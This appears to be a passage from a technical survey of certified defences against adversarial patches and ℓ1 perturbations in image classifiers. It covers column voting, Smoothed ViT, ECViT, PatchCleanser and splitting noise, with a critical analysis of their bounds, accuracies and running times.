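Because each token carries its own position, the network can work on any subset of them. Smoothed ViT discards every token whose square is completely masked and processes the rest. A band of width b leaves about hb/p² tokens, and the cost falls to

(hb/p²)² d + (hb/p²) d².

The attention term shrinks by a factor of (w/b)² and the fully connected term by w/b. The fully connected term usually dominates because d is larger than the number of tokens. In ViT-B, the largest transformer that Salman and colleagues used, d is 768 and a full image has 196 tokens.

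With b = 19, w/b is about 12, but the actual speedup is smaller because the network has to keep every token the band touches, and a 19-pixel band touches two or three of the 14 columns of tokens. In measurements, an undefended ViT-B classifies 1,024 images in 0.95 seconds, so 224 full passes would take about 213 seconds. With token dropping, the vote takes 31.5 seconds, 6.8 times faster. The base classifier's accuracy barely changes, since the discarded tokens contained no part of the image.

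### Keeping every t-th column

Neighbouring bands show nearly the same pixels, so many votes are redundant. A strided vote uses only the bands that start at columns 0, t, 2t and so on. Setting t = 10 leaves 23 of the 224 bands.

Salman and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet. The patches are 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and the times are for 1,024 images on an Nvidia A100 card.

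| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.1% | – | 0.67 |
| Undefended ViT-B | 81.8% | – | 0.95 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, b = 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-S, b = 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 19, t = 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

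The strided ViT-B takes about 3 milliseconds per image, about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50. This figure is averaged over a large batch and excludes image loading, so processing frames one at a time from a camera would take longer per image. The strided times also look calculated rather than measured, because for every model they equal the unstrided time divided by the stride t, to the last printed digit, even though a stride of 10 leaves 23 of the 224 bands, slightly more than a tenth.

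Some of the speedup since 2020 comes from hardware. Levine and Feizi's smoothed ResNet-50 took 2.49 seconds per image with 299 columns. The smoothed ResNet-50 in the table uses the same method but takes 0.15 seconds per image because it runs on a newer card, with large batches and fewer columns.

Both savings also make a vote over square blocks possible on ImageNet, where the full set has 50,176 blocks. With the smaller ViT-S, blocks of 75 pixels and t = 10, a strided block vote is only 2.8 times slower than an undefended ResNet-50. Even with the best block size and stride, though, ViT-B certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images with blocks than with columns.

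### How many strided bands a patch can touch

A patch of side m touches the bands that start at any of m + b − 1 consecutive columns. If only every t-th column is a starting point, at most

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/t⌉

of the remaining bands touch the patch, where the brackets mean rounding up. The appendix of Salman and colleagues' paper has a different formula, ⌈(m + t − 1)/t⌉, which doesn't include the width of the band. This must be a mistake. For t = 1 it gives Δ = m, whereas the same paper correctly uses m + b − 1 for the full set of columns.

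The published accuracies fit the formula with b. The table below compares the two for b = 19 and t = 10, at the three patch sizes in the paper.

| Patch side m | Δ with b in the formula | Δ as printed | Certified accuracy, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5 | 4 | 36.9% |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 36.9% |
| 39 | 6 | 5 | 31.4% |

Patches of 23 and 32 pixels give identical certified accuracy, as they should if both can change five votes. This holds for all six networks the paper lists at this width and stride. Under the printed formula, patches of 32 and 39 pixels should match instead, but they differ by 5.5 points. The experiments therefore seem to have used the right threshold, but anyone who implements the printed one would issue false certificates.

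Rounding up also explains why striding lowers certified accuracy much more at one patch size than at another. A 32-pixel patch touches 50 of 224 bands without striding (22.3%) and 5 of 23 with it (21.7%), and certified accuracy drops by only 1.4 points. For a 23-pixel patch, the share rises from 18.3% to 21.7%, and certified accuracy drops from 43.8% to 36.9%. Rounding adds most when m + b − 1 is just above a multiple of t, as with the 23-pixel patch, where 41 is rounded up to 50. It adds least when m + b − 1 is a multiple of t or just below one. Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy can rise or fall as the stride increases, which is what this rounding would produce.

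The formula can undercount the bands a patch touches near the edge of the image. The bands wrap around from the right edge to the left, and 224 is not a multiple of 10, so the last starting point, 220, is only four columns from the first. A 32-pixel patch covering columns 0 to 31 touches six bands (those starting at 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30), one more than the formula allows. The same happens if the patch starts at column 1, 2, 3 or 4. Patches of 23 pixels never touch more than five bands.

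This may affect reported results, depending on how the released code treats the right edge, which the paper's description of the strided set does not specify. If the code wraps the bands and uses Δ = 5, an image with a lead of 11 votes would count as certified against 32-pixel patches, even though a patch could change six votes and overturn the result. If the code leaves out the bands that would cross the edge, Δ = 5 is correct. A stride that divides 224, such as 8, avoids the problem, and so does counting the affected bands separately for each patch position.

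### Where the accuracy came from

Certified accuracy rose from about 14% in 2020 to 38% with Smoothed ViT, but the change of architecture accounts for less of the gain than this comparison suggests. Salman and colleagues give enough detail to separate the causes, at least roughly.

| Model, 32 × 32 patches | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's ResNet-50 | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50, retrained with early stopping, b = 19 | 18.3% |
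| ResNet-50, trained and tested at b = 37 | 27% |
| ViT-S, similar in size, at its best width | about 33% |
| ViT-B, about four times larger, b = 25 | 38.8% |

Early stopping keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training. ResNets overfit badly when trained on narrow bands, so later versions are worse. The appendix reports a gain of nearly 10 points from using an earlier checkpoint, but the main table shows a gain of only 4.3 points. The retrained network also started from weights already trained on whole images.

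The width of the band mattered more. Levine and Feizi tried different widths on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where each test took a lot of computation. A ResNet-50 gains about 9 points when its training bands are 37 pixels wide instead of 19, but less than 1 point when the bands are widened only at test time. ViTs are less sensitive to the training width. They can train on narrow bands and vote over wider ones, which improves their clean accuracy with little loss of certified accuracy.

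At b = 19, ViT-S beats the similarly sized ResNet-50 by 13 points. When each model uses its best width, the difference is about 6 points, so more than half of the 13-point gap came from a width that didn't suit the ResNet.

Even this smaller advantage may depend on the training procedure. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports results for both kinds of network, which the team trained themselves. At b = 19, their smoothed ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, certified 35.0% of images, while a plain smoothed ViT-B with a similar number of parameters certified 28.7%. Salman and colleagues had found the opposite order for large networks, with 28.1% for a Wide ResNet-101 and 38.3% for ViT-B. The transformer's speed advantage is much clearer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the ResNeXt-101 took 568 seconds to process 1,024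 images and the ViT-B took 137, even without token dropping.

### ECViT

Chen and colleagues' own method, ECViT, changes both the training and the attention layers. A narrow band gives the base classifier little to work with, so they train it to reconstruct the surroundings of the band as well as to name the class. Reconstructing a whole image from one band is too hard to learn at once, and the training therefore has three stages:

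1. The network sees 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It sees a band with 30% of the image and reconstructs the 60% around that band.
3. It sees only a band of width b and reconstructs the 30% around it.

The network learns to predict tokens that another trained network computes from the full image, rather than pixels. Training minimizes the classification error plus 1,000 times the reconstruction error, a weight that balances the influence of the two.

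ECViT cuts an image of width w into adjacent bands of width b and computes attention only within each band. One forward pass then handles ⌈w/b⌉ bands, and b passes cover all w starting positions. With w = 224 and b = 37, ECViT needs 37 passes instead of 224.

On ImageNet, ECViT with a ViT-B network and b = 37 reached 78.6% clean accuracy and certified 41.7% of images against 32 × 32 patches. It processed 1,024 images in 40.5 seconds on an Nvidia V100, including preprocessing. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.5% clean accuracy and certified 76.4% of images against 4 × 4 patches, compared with 90.8% and 67.6% for Smoothed ViT.

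The size of ECViT's gain on ImageNet depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues compare it with their own plain ViT-B, which certifies 31.9% at b = 37, and find a gain of nearly 10 points. They attribute 6.9 of these points to using one reconstruction stage and 2.9 to adding the other two. But Salman and colleagues' ViT-B already certified 38.2% at the same width. ECViT improves on that model by 3.5 points in certified accuracy and 5.4 points in clean accuracy.

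Later column votes have not done much better. Zhou and colleagues list certified accuracy of 41.4% for ViP (2022) and 41.2% for VOT (2024), both with clean accuracy of about 71%.

### Small windows in a single pass

Other defences compute many local votes, similar to block votes, in a single forward pass. They use convolutional networks such as BagNet, in which each output depends only on a small window of the image, for example one 33 pixels wide. A patch can influence only the outputs whose windows it touches.

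The defences differ in how they combine the local outputs. Clipped BagNet limits how much any single window can add to a class's score. PatchGuard removes the group of neighbouring windows with the strongest evidence for a class, in case a patch caused it, and adds up the rest. BagCert trains the network directly to enlarge the margin its certificate depends on.

Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert are all fast. Salman and colleagues measured about 3 seconds for 1,024 ImageNet images with each of the first two, and they quote 8.6 seconds for BagCert from its original publication. Against 32 × 32 patches, Clipped BagNet certifies 7.1% of images, BagCert 22.9% and PatchGuard 26.0%, with clean accuracy between 45% and 55%. The strided ViT-B takes about as long as Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard and has higher certified and clean accuracy than all three. PatchGuard's guarantee also doesn't cover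 patches larger than the region it removes, so a version built for 23-pixel patches certifies 32.3% of images at that size and none at 32 pixels.

### Covering the patch

Unlike the column vote, which hides most of the image, the most accurate defences hide only a small part of it. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, uses square masks placed so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough, arranged in a six-by-six grid with steps of 33 pixels.

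1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and classify the image again with every second mask added. If all these answers match the first mask's answer, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer from step 1.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch, and let M be a mask that covers it. Under M, the altered image is identical to the masked clean image, so the network classifies it correctly. If all the answers in step 1 agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, any mask with a wrong answer fails step 2, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If M is in the minority, it passes step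 2, because the answer stays correct under every second mask. If M is in the majority, the majority answer is correct, and step 3 returns it if no mask passes step 2.

Like the vote count, this proof involves no probabilities and works for any network. The masking also leaves far more of the image visible. Two masks of 64 × 64 pixels hide at most 16% of the image, whereas keeping only a 19-pixel band hides 91.5%. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and certifies 62.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the image.

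PatchCleanser's certificate checks every mask and every pair of masks, so 36 masks require 36 + 630 = 666 forward passes. Zhou and colleagues cite 38 to 40 hours for certifying the ImageNet validation set with PatchCleanser. At the A100 speed in the earlier table, the strided ViT-B would need under three minutes and the full column vote about 26 minutes. The GPUs differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. For a prediction without a certificate, PatchCleanser needs only 36 passes when all the masked predictions agree, which is comparable to the full column vote with token dropping.

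The network also needs to be trained on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German traffic sign benchmark, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. A normally trained ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of the 2,000 test images, because the masks themselves disrupted its predictions. Under an actual patch attack, it was slightly less accurate with the defence (74.6%) than without it (76.6%). After training on masked images, it certified 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell by 2.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 55-point difference is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

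PatchCURE, a 2024 defence from the same research group, combines masks with small windows to reduce computation. Its early layers use the small windows and run only once. PatchCURE then masks their outputs instead of the pixels and reruns only the later layers for each mask. A patch corrupts every output whose window it touches, so the masks have to cover more of the image, which probably lowers certified accuracy somewhat. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, PatchCURE reached 81.4% clean accuracy and certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against 32 × 32 patches.

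### Column voting in 2025 and 2026

The published results for 2% patches on ImageNet are as follows. They come from several research groups that used different networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | limits each window's score | 49.5% | 7.1% | 1 |
| BagCert | trains small windows for a large margin | 45.3% | 22.9% | 1 |
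| PatchGuard | removes suspicious windows | 54.6% | 26.0% | 1 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, t = 10 | votes over 23 bands | 68.3% | 36.9% | 23, mostly masked |
| ECViT-B | votes over 224 bands | 78.6% | 41.7% | 37 |
| PatchCURE | masks intermediate outputs | 81.4% | 53.4% | 1, with later layers repeated |
| PatchCleanser | masks pixels in pairs | 83.9% | 62.1% | 666 |

Column voting is no longer competitive in accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about 20 points lower than PatchCleanser's, and its clean accuracy is lower too. Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they ran VOT and PatchCURE on the same base model. On ImageNet, PatchCURE was 12 points higher in certified accuracy and 10 points higher in clean accuracy. It also did better on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNette.

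Better training has since raised the certified accuracy of masking defences. In a comparison by Lyu and colleagues, MSGreedyCutout, which they call the most competitive earlier defence for transformers, certifies 64.9% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. They report 75.5% for their own method, CertMask. It uses a single round of masks and covers every possible patch position with at least k of them (k = 6 in the main experiments). If one class gets exactly k votes while the others disagree, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

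The 75.5% should not count as a certificate in the same sense as the other figures. The four theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but none proves that the voting rule then returns the correct class, and with an arbitrary network it might not. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch all give the correct answer. An attacker who controls the remaining votes can leave one of them correct and switch the rest to a single wrong class. The correct class then has seven votes instead of six, so the special rule does not apply and the majority vote returns the wrong class.

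The claim that CertMask is faster than PatchCleanser is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grows with the square, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 passes.

Some recent methods give weaker guarantees. Certified detection guarantees only that the system will raise an alarm if a patch changes the prediction, not that it will recover the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents a detector that can certify almost every image it classifies correctly. Other methods guarantee only that the correct class stays among the k highest-ranked ones. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025)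 presents a method of this kind that still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96, depending on the test.

The column vote still takes less computation to certify than masking defences, and one set of votes still gives a certificate for every patch size. For several years it also had an advantage on images that might already contain a patch, but MRCert, a masking defence by Zhou and colleagues, now certifies such images too by testing up to four masks at a time. If no combination of four masks changes the prediction on a clean image, that image and all its patched versions receive a certificate and the same label.

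This stricter guarantee holds for far fewer images. With 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, MRCert gives it for 15.6% of images and VOT for 12.1%. With 16 × 16 patches, the figures are 38.7% and 30.5%. The vote is still slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 with the larger patches, at 28.6% against 28.2%, but its clean accuracy there is 8 points lower. Certifying the ImageNet validation set with MRCert takes 34 hours on one RTX 3090.

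## Small total pixel change: one shared random number instead of one per pixel

A patch attacker can change only one region, in any way, while an ℓ1 attacker can change any pixel as long as the total size of the changes, called the ℓ1 distance, stays within a limit. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white adds 3 to the distance, because a colour pixel has three values. An ℓ1 radius of 4.0 covers one such change, or changing 1,020 values anywhere in the image by one brightness level (1/255) each. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level would give a distance of about 12.

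The column vote gives no protection here, because changing one value by one level in each of the 32 columns alters every band with a total change of only 0.13. The noise has to act on all the values at once, and a small change to the image must still leave most of the noisy copies unchanged.

### Uniform noise

Before 2021, the best ℓ1 certificates came from adding an independent random number, uniform between −λ and λ, to each value of the image. Lee et al. proved the guarantee in 2019 but ran no experiments with it. Let p_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to class c. For any two inputs x and x′ = x + δ,

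|p_c(x) − p_c(x′)| ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ),

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. In other words, the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(2λ) in ℓ1 distance.

To prove this, picture the noisy copies of x as a cube centred on x, with sides of length 2λ and one dimension for each value in the image. The noisy copies of x′ fill the same cube shifted by δ. Where the cubes overlap, both inputs have the same copies with the same density, so this region contributes equally to both vote shares. The overlap has length 2λ − |δ_i| in dimension i, and the share of each cube that lies outside it is

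1 − ∏(1 − |δ_i|/2λ) ≤ Σ|δ_i|/2λ = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

If any pixel changes by more than 2λ, the cubes do not overlap, but then the bound is above 1 and holds trivially. The proof requires noise that is independent across pixels, because otherwise the noisy copies would not fill the cube evenly.

The leading class A can lose at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the votes, and the runner-up B can gain at most the same share. A therefore stays ahead within the radius

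R = λ(p_A − p_B).

With uniform noise, even a unanimous vote certifies an ℓ1 radius of at most λ. Gaussian noise certifies the same radius in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length, and this radius has no upper limit. If both kinds of noise have standard deviation σ, then λ = √3σ, and the uniform formula gives the larger radius when p_A is below about 0.93 and all the other votes go to one class. At p_A = 0.8, the radii are 1.04σ for uniform noise and 0.84σ for Gaussian noise.

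Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, gave a theoretical reason for choosing uniform noise. They showed that, in a certain sense, the best additive noise against ℓ1 attacks has a density whose contours are cubes. They also ran the first experiments with uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, it certified 59% of images at radius 1.0 and 18% at radius 4.0. The best earlier method, which used Laplace noise, certified 39% and 3%.

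These certificates came from the usual sampling procedure, which used 64 noisy copies of the image to pick the winning class and 100,000 to bound its share of the votes. Sampling was needed because independent noise has far too many outcomes to evaluate them all.

### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi found a kind of noise that gives the same Lipschitz bound without having to be independent between pixels. They cut the range of pixel values at a random point and keep only which side of the cut a pixel's value is on, instead of adding a random number to the value.

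When λ is at least 0.5, the method draws a split point s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ for each value x_i in the image.

- If s_i is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the noisy value is the middle of the piece that contains x_i. This is s_i/2 if x_i ≤ s_i, and (1 + s_i)/2 if x_i > s_i.
- If s_i is 1 or more, it makes no cut, and the noisy value is 1/2 whatever x_i was.

For example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 if the split point is 0.4, becomes 0.55 if it is 0.1, and becomes 0.5 if it is 1.7.

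A larger λ hides more of the image, because on average only a fraction 1/(2λ) of the values have their range cut. At λ = 6.06, the largest setting in the experiments, this is about 8%, or roughly 250 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. For these values, the noisy copy shows only whether the original was above or below the cut. All other values become the same mid-grey, much like the blanks in randomized ablation. When λ is below 0.5, the method cuts the range repeatedly, at s_i, s_i + 2λ, s_i + 4λ and so on, and again replaces x_i with the middle of the piece that contains it.

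If x and x′ use the same split points, their noisy values at position i are identical unless s_i falls between x_i and x′_i. That gap has length |δ_i|, and s_i is uniform over a length of 2λ, so the values differ with probability |δ_i|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that at least one position differs is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Otherwise, the noisy images are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label, so no vote share can change by more than ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

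This is the same bound as for uniform noise, and it gives the same radius λ(p_A − p_B). Each s_i has to be uniform on its own, but the union bound holds even if the s_i depend on one another, so a single random number can determine all the split points.

### One shared number for the whole image

An image file stores each value as one of 256 levels (0, 1/q, 2/q and so on up to 1, with q = 255). For such quantized inputs, the split points only need to lie halfway between levels, at 1/(2q), 3/(2q) and so on up to 2λ. This gives 2λq positions, with λ rounded down slightly so that the number is whole.

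Before training, Levine and Feizi draw a fixed offset v_i for every position in the image. They then set

s_i = (s + v_i) mod 2λ,

where s is one split point shared by the whole image, and "mod 2λ" means that a sum beyond 2λ starts again from 0. As s runs through its 2λq possible values, each s_i also takes every value exactly once, as the proof requires. The smoothed classifier is the vote over these N = 2λq noisy copies, so N forward passes give its exact vote counts.

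Changing one value by one brightness level moves it past a single split position, which changes at most one of the N copies. An attacker who changes the image by k levels in total can therefore affect at most k votes, so Δ = k. With the lead L defined as for patches, the certificate covers ⌊L/2⌋ levels, or an ℓ1 radius of ⌊L/2⌋/255. At λ = 6.06 there are 3,091 votes. A radius of 4.0 then requires a lead of 2,040 votes, or 2,041 if the leading class would lose a tie.

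The offsets come from a pseudorandom generator, and the classifier must use the same ones every time. In the code that Levine and Feizi released, the user passes the same seed, 0, for training and testing. Whatever the offsets are, the noisy copies of two nearby images coincide for nearly all values of s, so the certificate holds even if the attacker knows the offsets. Copies made with stored Gaussian noise vectors don't coincide in this way. When λ is at least 0.5, rounding errors can't reveal x_i, because the noisy value depends on it only through a comparison with s_i.

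Using different offsets spreads the cuts over all the copies, so each copy keeps some information about the image. Equal offsets would be simpler, and the certificate would still be valid, but every pixel would have the same split point, and the whole image would turn grey whenever that point was above 1. The base classifier would have to give all the grey copies the same label. Once λ is above 1, these copies form a majority, so the smoothed classifier would return the same class for every image. At λ = 6.06, 2,836 of the 3,091 copies would be grey.

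### An example with five votes

In this example, an image has two values, each at one of five levels (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1), so q = 4. With 2λ = 5/4, the five split positions are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 9/8. The offset is 0 for the first value and 1/2 for the second. The table shows all five noisy copies of the image (1/4, 3/4), and of the same image after an attacker has raised the first value by one level.

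| Split points | Copy of (1/4, 3/4) | Copy of (1/2, 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 and 5/8 | 9/16, 13/16 | 9/16, 13/16 |
| 3/8 and 7/8 | 3/16, 7/16 | **11/16**, 7/16 |
| 5/8 and 9/8 | 5/16, 1/2 | 5/16, 1/2 |
| 7/8 and 1/8 | 7/16, 9/16 | 7/16, 9/16 |
| 9/8 and 3/8 | 1/2, 11/16 | 1/2, 11/16 |

Only the second copy differs, because 3/8 is the only split position between 1/4 and 1/2. The other four copies are identical, so their votes can't change.

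Suppose the base classifier votes 4 to 1 for class A. A change of one level can turn this into 3 to 2, and A still wins. A change of two levels could make it 2 to 3, so the certificate covers exactly one level. The radius formula gives the same result, since λ(p_A − p_B) = 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8 is between one level (1/4) and two (1/2). A unanimous vote would cover two levels.

Independent split points would require evaluating 5² = 25 copies, or 5^d for an image with d values. Sharing one random number keeps the count at five.

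### Why added noise cannot share one random number

The guarantee for uniform noise no longer holds when all pixels share one random number. In the earlier counterexample, the vote share changed by 1 between the inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), although the bound on the change for λ = 0.5 is 0.4.

Splitting noise with one shared split point s between 0 and 1 satisfies the bound for the same inputs and base classifier, which returns 1 when the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. If s lies between the two coordinates, the noisy values differ by 0.5 and the classifier returns 1. Otherwise they are equal and it returns 0. For these inputs, the vote share is therefore the distance between the coordinates, which is 0.6 for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4). The vote shares differ by 0.4, the largest difference the bound permits.

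Adding the same random number to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged, and these differences can distinguish an image from its neighbours in every noisy copy. Splitting the range of pixel values at s keeps only whether each value is above or below s, so different images can have the same noisy copy. When s is between 0.4 and 0.6, both inputs become ((1 + s)/2, s/2).

At λ = 0.5, the noisy value of a single pixel has the same distribution under both kinds of noise, apart from a change of scale. Levine and Feizi proved that the distributions of whole noisy images match only when the noise is independent between pixels, so they do not match when all pixels share one random number.

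### Results

Levine and Feizi compared their method with uniform noise on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using the same network architecture and training settings. They trained each method with and without stability training, which penalizes the network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy versions of an image. They tested 15 noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius.

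| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | Uniform noise with stability training | Splitting noise, exact | Splitting noise with stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| 1.0 | 58.4% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 61.0% |
| 2.0 | 43.2% | 47.1% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| 3.0 | 26.0% | 38.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 17.1% | 27.1% | 33.6% | 36.5% |

The exact method's advantage grows from about one point at radius 0.5 to nine points at radius 4.0 when each method uses the form of training that works better for it. Without stability training, the exact method certifies almost twice as many images at radius 4.0 as uniform noise does.

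Stability training is not clearly worthwhile for the exact method. At radius 4.0, it adds about three points of certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy from 65.4% to 55.0%. At radii up to 2.5, it also lowers certified accuracy. For uniform noise, it helps at every radius.

Yang and colleagues also trained uniform-noise classifiers with extra data. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, they certified 33% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 4.0, still less than the exact method did without extra data. At radius 0.5, uniform noise with extra data certified 74%, slightly more than the exact method's 72%.

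With either form of training, the exact method did best at radius 4.0 when using the highest noise level Levine and Feizi tested. Still higher noise might therefore certify more images at this radius.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 500 images at three noise levels. The exact method again certified more images than uniform noise in every setting. Stability training reduced its clean accuracy, especially at high noise.

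The choice of offsets makes little difference. Levine and Feizi repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments without stability training for two more seeds, retraining all the networks. Across the three seeds, the best certified accuracies at each radius were within 0.65 percentage points. At radius 4.0, the accuracies were 33.6%, 33.1% and 33.5%.

### Exact counting or better noise?

The new method changed both how votes are counted and the form of the noise. To separate the effects of these changes, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent split points and the usual sampling procedure. This version has the new noise but not the exact count.

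Which change matters more depends on the noise level. At the lowest level, a standard deviation of 0.15, all three methods perform about equally, though uniform noise with stability training is slightly ahead of the exact method. At medium levels, the two sampled methods are nearly equal and the exact method beats both, so the gain comes from the switch to exact counting. At high levels, most of the gain comes from the form of the noise, since the largest gap is between the two sampled methods.

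Levine and Feizi attribute the gain at medium levels to eliminating estimation error. The random error itself must account for only a small part of the gain. With 100,000 samples and a true share of 83%, the lower bound is typically about 0.4 percentage points too low. Even at the highest noise level, this shortens the radius by only about 0.04, which would lower certified accuracy by well under one point.

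As with the column vote, switching from a majority rule to a plurality rule probably matters more. The shared offsets may also help, because the network is tested on the same N noise patterns it saw during training, while independent noise produces a new pattern every time.

At high noise levels, uniform noise is harder for the network to learn from than splitting noise. With λ = 1.5, two thirds of the noisy values fall between −0.5 and 1.5. Any original value could have produced these with equal probability, so they carry no information about the original, and the network has to learn to ignore the whole range. Under splitting noise, the uninformative values are all exactly 1/2, which is easier to learn to ignore.

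A simple formula applied to each pixel would turn independent uniform noise into independent splitting noise, so a network could in principle learn the conversion itself. Levine and Feizi tested this by putting a denoising network, trained in three different ways, in front of the classifier. Splitting noise still did better at standard deviations of 2.0 and above, so the networks did not learn the conversion well enough.

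Exact counting helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise. This is surprising, because votes could scatter widely across 1,000 classes, and comparing the winner with the actual runner-up should then help more. One possible reason is that an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, so some 12,000 remain informative even when only 8% get a cut. The base classifier may therefore answer more consistently from one copy to the next, and when nearly all the votes agree, the two rules give almost the same radius.

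### Running time

At the highest noise level, exact certification took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, while sampling with uniform noise took 13.44 seconds, about 33 times as long. Sampling is slower because it needs 100,064 forward passes, about 32 times as many as the exact method's 3,091.

The number of passes does not depend on the noise level for sampling, but grows in proportion to it for the exact method. The table gives the number of passes for several noise levels, each stated as the standard deviation of uniform noise with the same λ.

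| Standard deviation σ = λ/√3 | Largest possible radius λ | Forward passes | Values with a cut in each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 132 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 441 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 883 | 29% |
| 2.0 | 3.46 | 1,766 | 14% |
| 3.5 | 6.06 | 3,091 | 8% |

Each additional pass raises the largest possible radius by 1/510, because one more vote can offset half a brightness level. Doubling that radius therefore takes twice as many passes. The exact method would become slower than sampling only when λ reached about 196. At that point, each noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image would have cuts in only about eight of its values.

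The speedup also depends on the choice of 100,000 samples. Large samples matter less for uniform noise than for Gaussian noise, because the radius for uniform noise is a linear function of the vote share. If all 100,000 copies agree, the sampled radius is 99.99% of λ. With 10,000 samples, estimation error would typically shorten the radius at the highest noise level by about 0.14, which might lower certified accuracy by one point. Sampling would then take about 1.4 seconds per image, so the exact method would be three times faster instead of 33 times.

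As with the column vote, sampling is faster if you need a prediction but no certificate. Uniform smoothing can predict from 64 copies, but the exact method still needs all 3,091.

### In what sense the bound is tight

No choice of offsets allows a Lipschitz constant below 1/(2λ). One base classifier that reaches this limit returns 1 when the first noisy value is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. On an all-black image, the noisy value is never above 1/2, so the vote share is 0. If the first pixel value changes from 0 to 1, the noisy value is above 1/2 whenever its split point is below 1, which happens in a share 1/(2λ) of the copies when λ is at least 0.5. This ℓ1 change of 1 moves the vote share by exactly 1/(2λ), so a smaller constant would give false certificates for this classifier.

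The certified radius may still be smaller than the true one. A radius formula is tight if, for every vote share, some base classifier changes its answer at the certified distance. The Gaussian formula is tight in ℓ2, and Yang and colleagues showed that the formula for independent uniform noise is tight in ℓ1. With splitting noise, tightness depends on how the split points are related.

Equal offsets are not useful in practice, but they show how the formula can miss some robustness. Suppose there are two classes and λ = 2, so that three quarters of the copies are completely grey. If a class has 90% of the votes, the grey copies must be voting for it, because the other copies supply only 25%. That class therefore keeps at least 75% of the votes on every possible image, and no attack can change the answer. The formula gives a radius of only 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6, because it uses only the vote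 shares and ignores how the copies are related.

### Later ℓ1 results

The highest ℓ1 figures published since then are not valid certificates. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0, nearly twice the 42.7% of the exact method. They use a network trained without noise and avoid running it on many noisy copies. Their procedure has four steps:

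1. Run the network once and approximate its response to small input changes by a linear function.
2. Use this function to approximate the distribution of the class scores under noise by a Gaussian.
3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1.
4. Draw samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class has the largest share, and apply the usual confidence bound to this count.

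The confidence bound covers the random error in step 4, but not the approximation error in the first three steps. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of the third step, but only when the noise barely changes the class scores, and its bound contains a constant that the certification procedure never computes. A certificate would need a bound on the total error for each image. The theory also assumes Gaussian noise, whereas the 81.0% figure is for uniform noise.

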